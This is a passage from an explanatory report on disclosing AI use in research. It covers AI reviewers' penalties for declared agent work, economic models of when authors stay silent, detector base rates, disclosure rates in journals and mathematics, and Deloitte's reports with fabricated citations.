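All six models penalised papers that AI had supposedly produced alone. For the agent statement, only the penalties from Jev, Sonnet and Argon were statistically significant. Unlike the others, Jev gives a probability for each possible rating and does not write text.

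Small penalties can change which papers are accepted. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. Even without the agent statement, some accepted papers would fall below the cutoff if the same model rated them again. With the statement, the three models that significantly penalised it rejected a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers. The effect would probably be smaller at real conferences, which use several reviewers and have a person make the final decision.

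All five language models applied a smaller agent penalty, or none, when they had to write a review before giving a rating. Flash's penalty for papers by AI alone fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. Perhaps a model that has to list a paper's strengths and weaknesses relies more on the paper and less on the label. If so, developers who use AI reviewers have an easy way to reduce this bias.

The researchers also tested versions of the statement that named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on four of the models. In every setting, ratings were lower when the statement named ChatGPT than when it named Claude, but the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Authors who name different tools could therefore get different ratings for the same work.

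The study has important limits. It used one wording for each level of AI use, and every statement reporting AI use included that the authors took responsibility, except the one that AI did everything. The models may have been reacting to that omission as well as to the AI's role. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, and none came from OpenAI. Leysen and colleagues disclose that Claude helped design the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the paper, which matters because two of the six reviewers were Claude models.

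People may make a similar distinction between a tool and an agent. Butler and colleagues cite an older study in which software engineers rejected code changes more often when the changes were labeled as the work of a machine acting alone. At Microsoft, the label named a human author who had used AI, and there was no detectable penalty.

This gives authors a reason to write vaguely. Most of the real statements that Leysen and colleagues read said that AI had "assisted" or "helped", which can describe almost any share of the work. A safety team that reports that an agent ran an evaluation could get a worse rating from an AI reviewer than a team that did the same but wrote only that AI helped.

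### Whether the penalty is fair

Marking work down because AI did much of it can be reasonable, since a reviewer sees only part of the work and has to guess about the rest. Suppose 5% of papers with experiments run by people contain a serious hidden fault, compared with 15% of papers with experiments run by agents. A reviewer who would give a sound paper 8 points and a faulty one 3 should expect an average of 7.75 for the first group and 7.25 for the second. That half-point difference is about the size of Argon's penalty, and it would be justified even for two papers with identical text.

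Leysen and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that doubt should lead to closer inspection of the work. Their AI reviewers lowered the ratings without checking any code or data. The researchers compare the penalty to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data.

They are right about a reviewer who can inspect the work, because checking it gives better information than guessing from the label. But many reviewers have only the finished paper, and careful reading would not reliably reveal an invented dataset like those Luo and colleagues found. Some discount is sensible in such cases. Its size is hard to choose, because the error rates in the illustration are invented and reviewers rarely have real ones for the agent in question.

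Judgements about the author are harder to defend. In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), Reif and colleagues point out that AI reduces the effort and ability a person needs to get a result. The quality of AI-assisted code, good or bad, would then be weaker evidence of its author's skill. This is a reason to be less certain about the author, but not to conclude that they are lazy or incompetent.

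The Chinese engineers' penalties also look more like prejudice than careful inference. The engineers penalised women and older workers more for the same code. Engineers who had adopted AI, and presumably knew most about its reliability, applied almost no penalty. These adopters may have been too lenient because they were defending their own habits, but that would not explain the extra penalty for women.

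### Colleagues who know each other

Participants in Reif's experiments were giving first impressions of strangers, and she told Dolan that the effects might be weaker when evaluators already know the person. Schilke and Reimann mention the same limit. At Microsoft, engineers reviewed code by fictional authors in a session of about half an hour, and no real decision depended on their ratings.

Safety researchers often work with the same people for months and know whose scripts have failed before. A colleague's good record might therefore outweigh any label disclosing AI use, but one serious error in an AI-written script could also make a team suspicious of later ones. None of these experiments followed a team long enough to test either possibility, and none asked people to judge a safety evaluation.

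The experiments also did not test the disclosure that would help a safety reviewer most, that AI wrote the code and nobody has read it. Schilke and Reimann tested the opposite, a statement that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Microsoft's engineers read only that AI had assisted with the code, not whether the author had checked it. An AI developer could repeat the Microsoft experiment with its own staff and add a statement that the author had not read or tested the code. Reviewers might penalize that admission heavily, even in a company where AI use carries no stigma.

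## When silence pays: models of the decision to disclose

The experiments measure what people lose by admitting that they used AI. Someone deciding whether to disclose this also has to consider how likely others are to find out anyway and how badly they would react. A simple model combines these factors with the person's wish to be honest.

Let D be the penalty for disclosing, q the chance that someone discovers AI use that a person did not mention, S the loss if that happens, and h the value the person puts on candour. D, S and h must be in the same units, such as points of reputation. Silence pays when

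D > qS + h

Suppose a person loses 10 points by disclosing AI assistance and 100 if they hide it and are discovered. The chance of discovery is 5%, and they put no value on candour. Staying silent then loses them 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average, half as much as disclosing, because discovery is so unlikely.

If D falls by half, to 5, both choices carry the same loss, and any preference for honesty makes disclosing the better choice. If D stays at 10 but q rises to 0.12, the loss from silence is 12 points, so disclosing is better. A person who values candour at more than 5 points would have disclosed in the original case too.

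In the model, a selfish person (h = 0) does better by disclosing only when the chance of discovery, q, is greater than D ÷ S. If exposure were twice as harmful to that person as admission, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50%.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, build a fuller model of platforms such as YouTube, where creators must label AI-generated content and software tries to catch those who don't. Viewers value labelled work at a fraction f of what it would be worth unlabelled. If the software catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers apply that discount and multiply the result by a second fraction, k, because they trust the creator less. With no further punishment, disclosing is at least as good as hiding when

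f ≥ (1 − q) ÷ (1 − kq)

The paper's charts use q = 0.6 and k = 0.8, which gives a threshold of about 0.77. Even with a 60% chance of getting caught, creators do better by hiding AI use if viewers mark labelled work down by more than about 23%.

Creators in this model can also avoid AI altogether. When AI is moderately useful, those with the most hostile audiences avoid it, those with somewhat friendlier audiences use it secretly, and those with the friendliest disclose it. Once AI is useful enough, nobody avoids it, and the creators with the most hostile audiences also use it secretly. AI is probably already that useful to AI developers. Wu and colleagues find that the platform should stop punishing concealment at that point, but their platform wants to maximise its commission, while a developer may need accurate safety tests.

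### Credit, job security and vague rules

The wish for credit raises D most where colleagues treat the work as a sign of the author's skill, and hardly at all among engineers like those at Microsoft. D can be negative, because experienced workers in technical fields can sometimes present AI use as a sign of sophistication, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers.

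Fear of losing a job also raises D, and can raise it so much that threats of punishment no longer deter concealment. If a person expects to be dismissed once the employer sees how much of their work AI does, D may be about as large as S, since the employer can do little worse than dismiss them for hiding it. The person then does better by staying silent, unless discovery is nearly certain or they value candour highly.

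Some people respond by using less AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a workplace experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when others could see that they were using them, and their performance suffered. Workers who evaluated others did penalise AI use, treating three extra AI recommendations as slightly worse than one wrong answer.

Vague rules lower S, because a person who breaks no clear rule can plead a misunderstanding. They may also lower h, since people feel less obliged to report something nobody asked about. Even at ICML, a machine-learning conference, many survey respondents did not know the limits of acceptable AI use in peer review, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

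Unclear rules also make D hard to predict. Adding an AI tag satisfies RustPython's maintainers but breaks the rule at Requests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), which is about companies and investors, argues that silence can be the safest choice for someone who does not know what the audience wants. The model doesn't cover a programmer who never thinks of mentioning AI, because that person isn't weighing the consequences of disclosure.

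### Why silence should unravel

A classic result in economics suggests that this kind of silence should not last. Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) and Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) independently showed that sellers reveal what they know about a product if buyers assume the worst about anything left out.

For example, suppose five researchers have tested 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the AI-written code in their scripts, and each can prove it. If all five say nothing, a reviewer assumes each tested the average, 50%. The two who tested more than that gain by proving it. The average among the other three is now 25%, so the researcher who tested half also gains by disclosing. The average of the remaining two is then 12.5%, so the researcher who tested a quarter discloses as well. Only the researcher who tested nothing is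 still silent, and the reviewer can infer from the silence that none of the code was tested. Economists call this process unraveling.

The result depends on strict conditions. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can withhold facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can demand a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. Disclosure must also be free, and the buyer must be able to tell that the salesman has withheld something. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* likewise describes the result as dependent on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

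Claims about AI use often fail the first condition. An author may want to say "I used no AI" or "I checked every line", but anyone can write either sentence, whether or not it is true. If reviewers start to assume the worst about silence, dishonest authors will make the same claims as honest ones, and reviewers will no longer be able to use the claims to tell them apart. A claim of testing is easier to verify than a claim of having used no AI, because the author can share the hand-marked answers.

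The condition that the audience can tell when someone is withholding information often fails too. A reviewer may not know whether there was any AI use to disclose, whereas a car buyer knows that the seller has a service history.

Unraveling is often incomplete even where claims can be checked. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier food tend to use and makers of less healthy food often leave off. One reason may be that audiences are too trusting. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information revealed it only when it was favourable. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

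### What silence reveals

A reviewer's suspicion of an author who discloses nothing should depend on how many authors use AI and how many of those users disclose it. Suppose that 80% of authors use AI and 10% of the users disclose it. Of 100 authors, eight disclose, 72 use AI silently and 20 do not use it. The chance that a silent author used AI is therefore 72 ÷ 92, or about 78%, which is barely below the reviewer's initial estimate of 80%.

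| Share of AI users who disclose | Chance that a silent author used AI |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% |

The low rates in the table are realistic for some fields. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, which would put the disclosure rate near 2.5%.

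If reviewers made this calculation, they would change the author's incentives. Suppose D = 10 is the full gap in points between an author known to have used AI and one known not to have. A reviewer who thinks a silent author is 78% likely to have used AI should already deduct about 7.8 points. Disclosing would then lose the author only another 2.2 points, less than the 5 points the author would lose on average by risking discovery, so the author would do better to disclose.

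As more users disclosed, reviewers would have less reason to suspect silent authors, and the extra points lost by disclosing would rise. This difference would reach 5 points when 75% of users disclosed, and beyond that users would again do better to stay silent. In this illustration, sceptical reviewers would raise disclosure from 10% to about 75%. Their scepticism would also be unfair to the 20 authors who never used AI, who would lose points for something they did not do and could not easily disprove.

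Judging by the participants in the laboratory games, many reviewers would probably not be this sceptical without help. In an earlier version of their paper, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that people interpreted silence more accurately after learning how often players with each level of quality disclosed. An AI developer could easily do something similar by telling reviewers what share of its evaluation code is written by AI and what share of that AI-written code is labelled.

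### When reviewers cannot tell good work from bad

Widespread silence may also affect who succeeds. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, compare the problem to George Akerlof's 1970 account of adverse selection in the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars do not sell, and the average quality falls.

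In research, the buyers are hiring committees, editors and funders, who use a person's past work to predict what that person can do next. If AI produced an unknown share of the work, the prediction is less accurate, and committees may choose people skilled at using AI over people skilled at research.

Castellacci and colleagues consider the argument that only the quality of the output matters. On this view, chess bans computer help because a game is supposed to measure unaided reasoning, while science exists to produce knowledge. They accept part of this argument, but answer that institutions also have to allocate credit and judge future ability, and that nobody can verify how a result was produced if the process cannot be reconstructed.

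The reply is stronger at an AI developer, where every future project will also involve AI and skill at using it is part of the job. A bigger worry there is that managers cannot see how much checking researchers do. In a hypothetical case, one researcher produces eight evaluation scripts a month without reading them, while another produces four and tests each against hand-marked answers. A manager who sees only finished scripts will reward the first, and the second may learn to stop testing. Castellacci and colleagues do not measure anything like this. They show that the conditions for adverse selection exist in academic research, but not how far it has gone.

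They also treat disclosure as a commons problem, in which the author alone bears D while everyone who relies on the literature benefits. They conclude that disclosure should be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. But they expect researchers to "comply minimally where compliance is punished", so a mandate that leaves D high would mostly produce short, uninformative statements.

### True statements that reveal little

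The model so far treats disclosure as all or nothing, but an author can also disclose vaguely. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, calls this strategic vagueness. Loi's example is a statement that AI tools "were consulted during drafting", which meets the formal requirement without revealing how much AI did.

In the model, a vague statement is attractive because readers learn little from it, which keeps D small, and because it is true, which keeps S small. The author can also feel honest. But a reviewer deciding whether to open a scoring script learns little more from it than from silence.

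Authors can also understate AI's role without meaning to. Loi describes people who, when unsure whether AI's assistance was "substantial", decide that it wasn't, or who forget how much AI shaped the early stages because they rewrote the final draft. Others compare themselves with an imaginary author who accepted everything the AI produced, and conclude that their own use was modest.

Loi argues that the pressure to understate grows with the importance of the work, so that "where transparency matters most, we get least." The argument is based on incentives, not measurement, and the model shows what it depends on. In the original example with h = 8, the author loses 10 points by disclosing and 5 + 8 = 13 by staying silent, so the author discloses. For work three times as important, D and S might both triple while h stays the same. The author would then lose 30 points by disclosing and 15 +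 8 = 23 by staying silent, and so would stay silent.

But important work also attracts more readers. If that raised q from 5% to 8%, silence would lose 24 + 8 = 32 points and disclosure would again be the better choice. Loi writes about philosophy, where AI help with an argument leaves no trace a reviewer could find. An AI developer can keep session logs, so Loi's conclusion may hold for its researchers only if nobody checks those logs.

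### A test on economics papers

*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) allows a rare comparison between some of this theory and what authors do. Fourie searched economics papers from 24 working-paper series, which circulate research before formal publication, for statements that the authors had used generative AI. Of 16,300 papers issued between January 2023 and October 2026, 1,167 (7.2%) contained such a statement. The share rose from under 0.5% in the first half of 2023 to 21% in July to October 2026.

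More economists were presumably using AI, so this rise does not show that they have become more candid. Among papers whose prose a software detector flagged as resembling AI writing, about one in eight disclosed any AI use, close to the 10% in the worked example. This gives only a rough idea of how many stayed silent, because a flag does not prove AI use and the detector cannot identify AI-written code.

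Fourie also tested a theory about team size. When a paper with one author mentions AI, readers know who used it. When a paper with four authors does so without naming anyone, each author bears only part of the suspicion. In Fourie's model, an author gains from disclosing when

b > (s ÷ n) × (1 − r)

where b is the personal cost of withholding the truth, much like h, s is the loss from being known as the person who used AI, n is the number of authors, and r is the chance readers give to a silent paper having used AI. If s = 10 and r = 0.78, the extra stigma is 2.2 points for a lone author but only about 0.5 for each member of a team of four. Someone with b = 1 would keep quiet alone and disclose in the team. The model therefore predicts more disclosure from larger teams, even after readers adjust their suspicions.

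The raw data do not fit this prediction. In the 8,502 papers used for this comparison, solo authors disclosed most often, at 10.2%. The rate was 5.3% for pairs and 8.5% for teams of five or more. When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, team size made no statistically significant difference.

Fourie rejected a simpler account, in which each author independently decides whether to add a statement. If each had a 5% chance of adding one, a team of four would disclose 18.5% of the time, and the data show no such increase. The idea that teams dilute stigma is harder to reject. Fourie points out that if any author can veto a disclosure, larger teams have more people who might object, so they might disclose less. Since either pattern is consistent with the theory, team size is a weak test of it.

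The content of the disclosures only partly fits the theory. About four in five of the statements that Fourie could classify reported AI help with coding, data, analysis or similar work, whereas authors who mainly feared for their reputations might be expected to admit to using AI for editing and hide other uses. Authors may feel more obliged to mention such help, or it may be more common. Many did protect themselves through their wording. About half of the disclosures, or slightly more, stated limits on AI's role or said that people had checked its output.

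Fourie warns that the information on team size and disclosure is so concentrated in a few of the 24 series that it amounts to only about four equally informative ones. Fourie also fixed eight tests of possible explanations before seeing their results. Two could not produce an estimate, one of them because only one paper had the necessary history, and none of the other six gave a significant result after correction for multiple testing. Researchers who made no disclosure statement may also have used AI, so the study can measure only who discloses AI use, not who conceals it.

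AI models classified the disclosures, and no person independently validated the labels. Fourie disclosed this, and also that Gemini drafted the text, Claude edited it and GPT-6 Astra helped prepare the code. Fourie is the paper's only author, so there were no co-authors to share the stigma of disclosing AI use.

### Extra checks for people who admit using AI

Reviewers have good reason to check work more closely when they know AI wrote it, and some Linux maintainers wanted tags marking such work for this reason. But for the author, the extra scrutiny is part of D, because it takes time and may uncover faults that nobody would have looked for in a script from a colleague who didn't disclose AI use.

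In the earlier case where q is 0.12, the author loses 12 points by staying silent and 10 by disclosing. If the team adds a second review for every script labelled as AI-written, and the author loses another 4 points from the delay, the loss from disclosing rises to 14 and staying silent is again the better choice for the author. The rule was meant to improve oversight, but it leads the author to withhold information that reviewers need.

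The rule may not direct reviewers' attention very well either. Suppose a team has 100 scripts, of which AI wrote 80, and authors label eight of those. A reviewer with time to read eight scripts closely could read the eight labelled ones. Eight scripts chosen at random from the other 92 would include about six that AI wrote. The labels therefore lead the reviewer to only about two more AI-written scripts, and the other 72 get no extra attention under the rule.

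These are counts of AI-written scripts, not of faulty ones. If authors who disclose are also more careful, the labelled scripts may be the safer ones. But a detailed label might point the reviewer to an untested function, which a random choice would not do.

When 90% of users disclose, labels separate AI-written scripts from the rest much better. Extra checks for labelled work are therefore most useful where disclosure is already common, but they also give people a reason not to disclose. This effect should be weaker among safety researchers who see a second reader as partly a benefit. A team can also avoid the problem by choosing which scripts to check based on what depends on their results, whether or not the author mentioned AI.

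## Declared and detected AI use in papers and reports

To interpret a missing AI declaration, a reviewer needs to know how common AI use and disclosure are. Researchers have tried to estimate both for scientific papers. They can count declarations directly, but they have to infer undeclared use from the writing.

### Counting telltale words

AI models overuse certain words. Many of these words, such as "delves" and "potential", are stylistic and could appear in a paper on any subject, so new research topics cannot easily explain a sudden rise in their use. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used such words to estimate that authors had processed at least 10% of that year's biomedical abstracts with AI.

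The true share could be much higher than this minimum, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain with the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of the abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Extending the trend from 2018 to 2022, they calculated that it would have appeared in 33% without AI. At least 17% of the abstracts must therefore have had AI help. But some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained "these" anyway, so the full formula is

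share with AI help = (observed rate − human rate) ÷ (AI rate − human rate)

where each rate is the share of texts that contain the word. Nobody knows the rate among AI-assisted abstracts, but it can't exceed 100%. The share with AI help must then be at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25%.

Counting a single word misses many AI-assisted texts, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted paper does, so the method's minimum estimate of the share of AI-assisted papers is close to the true share. For full papers from December 2025, the estimate was 89%. In tests on simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the correct share.

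The 89% figure includes any paper in which AI wrote or edited some of the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

*What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes a study by Holzwarth and colleagues that found AI help in more than half of recent astronomy papers, few of which declared it. The weak point of the estimate is how often people use AI's favourite words when writing without AI. The researchers warn that this rate "stopped being observable in November 2022", when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People may since have picked up these words, which would make the estimates too high, or begun to avoid them, which would make them too low. The researchers think both effects are small compared with direct AI editing. They also cite a publisher's mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of respondents said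 they used AI for help with writing.

Another method compares a field's vocabulary with samples of human and AI writing, and calculates which mixture of the two fits best. The result depends on how the researchers produce the AI samples. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two such studies of the same computer science abstracts, which estimated 35% and 18%.

### Trained detectors and base rates

Word counts describe a whole field and cannot identify individual papers. A detector trained on examples scores one text at a time. The company unslop (2026), which sells such a detector, set it to flag 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. The company says the detector catches 85% of AI-written academic text at that setting.

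The detector flagged about a third of new papers on the preprint site arXiv. If it catches 85% of the papers it should flag and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, the true share was (0.33 − 0.004) ÷ (0.85 − 0.004), or about 39%.

The reliability of a flag on a single paper depends on the base rate, the share of all the texts that AI wrote. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 texts, the detector flags 180 of them and eight human texts, so a flag is right about 96% of the time. If AI wrote only 20, the same detector flags 18 of them and about ten human texts, so a flag is right about 65% of the time and more than a third of the accused authors are innocent.

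| Share of texts written by AI | Chance that a flagged text is AI-written | Chance that an unflagged text is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 96% | 2% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 48% |

The bottom row is probably closest to conditions at an AI developer. A flag there is almost always right, but it adds little to what the reviewer would already have assumed. About half of the unflagged texts are also AI-written.

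Detectors' error rates also differ between groups of authors. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, warn that formulaic technical prose and the phrasing of non-native English speakers can look like AI writing. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written text on average could wrongly flag a much higher percentage of the text written by those authors.

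Even a perfect text detector would not detect AI-run analysis or code. It would miss a researcher who let an agent run the experiments and analyse the results, then described it all in their own words, but it might flag someone who did all the research by hand and asked AI to fix the grammar. In the invented example, a detector might have caught the paragraph that the AI tool drafted, but if the researcher had rewritten that paragraph, the scoring script would still have been faulty.

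### 76 declarations in 75,172 papers

He and Bu studied 5,114 leading journals and the 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. By January 2025, 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these (3,556) required disclosure, and 27 banned AI.

Estimated AI use rose sharply from 2023, at similar rates in journals with and without an AI policy. The papers that He and Bu could read in full contained an average of about 15 AI-typical words each between 2020 and 2022, and more than 30 by 2025.

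Only 76 of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, or about 0.1%, declared that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. The 40-to-1 ratio that Leysen and colleagues cite, of papers with signs of AI use to papers that declared it, comes from those three months and implies that about 17% of papers showed such signs.

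The ratio is imprecise. The full-text sample included only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents fewer than 20 declarations. The search covered published papers, so it would have missed statements in cover letters or submission forms, where a few journals ask for them. It also deliberately excluded AI use for anything other than writing. But even if the true number of declarations were five times as high, eight papers would still show signs of AI use for each declaration.

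Other comparisons show smaller gaps. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, lists a survey of 416 researchers in which 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% reported disclosing it.

He and Bu's title overstates the policies' failure. Most of the policies allow AI help with writing, so they were never likely to reduce it. A better test is whether journals with policies get more declarations of AI use. Of all the journals, 70% had a policy, and two-thirds of the 76 declarations came from those journals, which is about what one would expect if the policies made no difference. However, He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and papers take months to publish, so many authors may have submitted their work before the policy existed.

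### What computer scientists declare

Computer scientists declare AI use much more often, at least at conferences that ask for it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found 13,867 disclosure statements, in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

The researchers also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI help with each of 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). They then compared the answers with what authors declared:

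| Task | Necessity of disclosure | ICLR statements that mention it | EMNLP statements that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic datasets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly declared the kinds of AI help that readers cared least about. Respondents most wanted to know about AI use in research design. Their average rating for wanting disclosure rose by about half a point when AI did most of a task under loose supervision. For data analysis, which includes turning a safety test's marks into rates, the median rose by a full point.

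The mismatch does not prove that authors hid the more important uses. The same pattern would appear if every author declared everything, because almost everyone edits text and few papers need synthetic data. To measure concealment, the researchers would have needed to know how many authors used AI for each task.

The content of the statements is a better reason for concern. Of the survey respondents, 71% wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. Nearly half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail that respondents considered least necessary. Such a list may reassure readers about the author, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the work AI was used for.

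In 95 ICLR submissions, authors used the same paragraph, word for word, to declare that AI had only polished the language and had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. The researchers ruled out shared authors as the explanation, and a text detector classified the paragraph as AI-generated. The declaration may be true of all 95 papers, but a reader can't learn much about a particular paper from a paragraph that its authors seem to have copied.

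The survey relied on volunteers, who probably cared about disclosure more than most. Computer scientists know AI tools unusually well, so their answers are a reasonable guide to what safety researchers would want to know.

### Mathematicians start to declare AI use

In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use. Abrishami, of the research group Epoch AI, found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share had risen to 25% by August, and that 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

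In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked by hand all 152 preprints that appeared in two areas of mathematics in one week of September. Fifty-three reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it only for things like language or figures, and six reported using no AI. The other 85 had no statement about AI use.

In July, *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) reported that mathematicians were all using AI tools but almost none disclosed it, because each preferred to let someone else go first. The essay predicted that a scandal would set the norm, but the disclosure rate was already rising quickly that summer.

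Part of the rise must come from authors having more AI use to declare. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI gained the ability to do mathematical research only in 2026. AI companies also openly credited famous results to their models, which may have made AI help seem less embarrassing. Some authors just needed to be asked. De Bie emailed all 152 papers' authors, and several of the 33 who had replied promised to add a statement.

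Readers can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, and increasingly a computer can too. A mathematician who discloses that AI found a proof therefore gives readers less reason to doubt the result than a safety researcher who discloses that AI ran an experiment the readers cannot repeat.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory, and mathematicians to treat it as part of the research. Such disclosures could follow De Bie's advice that authors name the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and whether they used it to explore ideas, prove results or review them. De Bie also advises authors who used no AI to say so, which would make a missing disclosure easier to interpret.

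### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians agree less about credit than about disclosure. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. But the paper that solved the Erdős unit distance problem listed only "OpenAI" as its author, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. When the blog named the employees who had prompted the AI and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company.

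Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta. By contrast, thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. Sloman reported in Scientific American that the International Mathematical Union planned to endorse the declaration.

Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a reply from one AI system's developers, who said that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about. They took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but credited the arguments to their system. This division would be more useful to a reviewer than a company's name on the title page because it identifies people who will answer for the result, but it doesn't guarantee that those people understand the argument well enough to explain it.

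Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving authors no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Under this rule authors would gain no credit by hiding AI help, since evaluators would subtract the same amount either way. But somebody would have to decide what AI could have done, and the answer would change with each new model. The rule would also penalise mathematicians who choose not to use AI.

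Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. Candidates would then also gain less from hiding AI use, because a theorem would help them little if they could not explain it. An AI developer could similarly reduce the incentive to hide AI use by asking researchers to explain their evaluation code.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

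In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book, attributed to a law professor at the same university, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) describes in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

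Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist sent it a list of suspicious references on 22 August. Deloitte's staff apologised and said the errors were limited to poorly transcribed citations and references, but did not tell the department that AI had caused them. On 2 September Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

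The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. This may have made it harder to notice that Deloitte had not disclosed other uses, since a client who has approved one use of AI can easily assume that there are no others. Deloitte admitted that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

The corrected report included a disclosure about AI. But Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentions only a new passage on the approved tools for analysing code, and nothing about the use of AI on citations, which had probably caused the errors.

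Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Rudge replied, in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*, that nobody could trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". The code analysis could still be correct despite the false footnotes, and Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a review of the whole report. But the faults went beyond transcription. According to the journalist's list, the report cited an article about welfare conditions to justify a point about software architecture. Such errors give readers good reason to doubt the parts they can't check.

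Deloitte agreed to the department's demand that it refund the final payment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's value. In December 2025, officials told senators that the Finance Department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government also decided that consultants on its main supplier panels must declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work and remain fully responsible for the result, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

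A year later, Western Australia asked Deloitte for its money back after paying A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Deloitte had declared in the study that AI helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, writes that the study still cited sources that do not exist and gave the total of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the wrong total. Readers of the declaration knew that AI had helped gather the research, but the false references became public only after someone posted about them on Reddit.

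## Whether knowing that AI did the work improves review

Disclosure can improve oversight only if reviewers act differently once they know that AI was used, for example by looking up the references in a consultant's report. Researchers have mostly tested this with computer code, because they can choose code with known faults and count how many people find them.

### Experiments with labelled code

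In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair bugs that GitHub Copilot had introduced into three Java programs. Half were told that AI had written the code. Those who were told fixed an average of 57.7% of the 12 bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 did not realise the code came from AI.

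The informed group also reported more effort, and eye-tracking showed that they spent longer looking closely at the material, 254 seconds per task compared with 207 for the other group. They also seemed to trace connections between parts of the code more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

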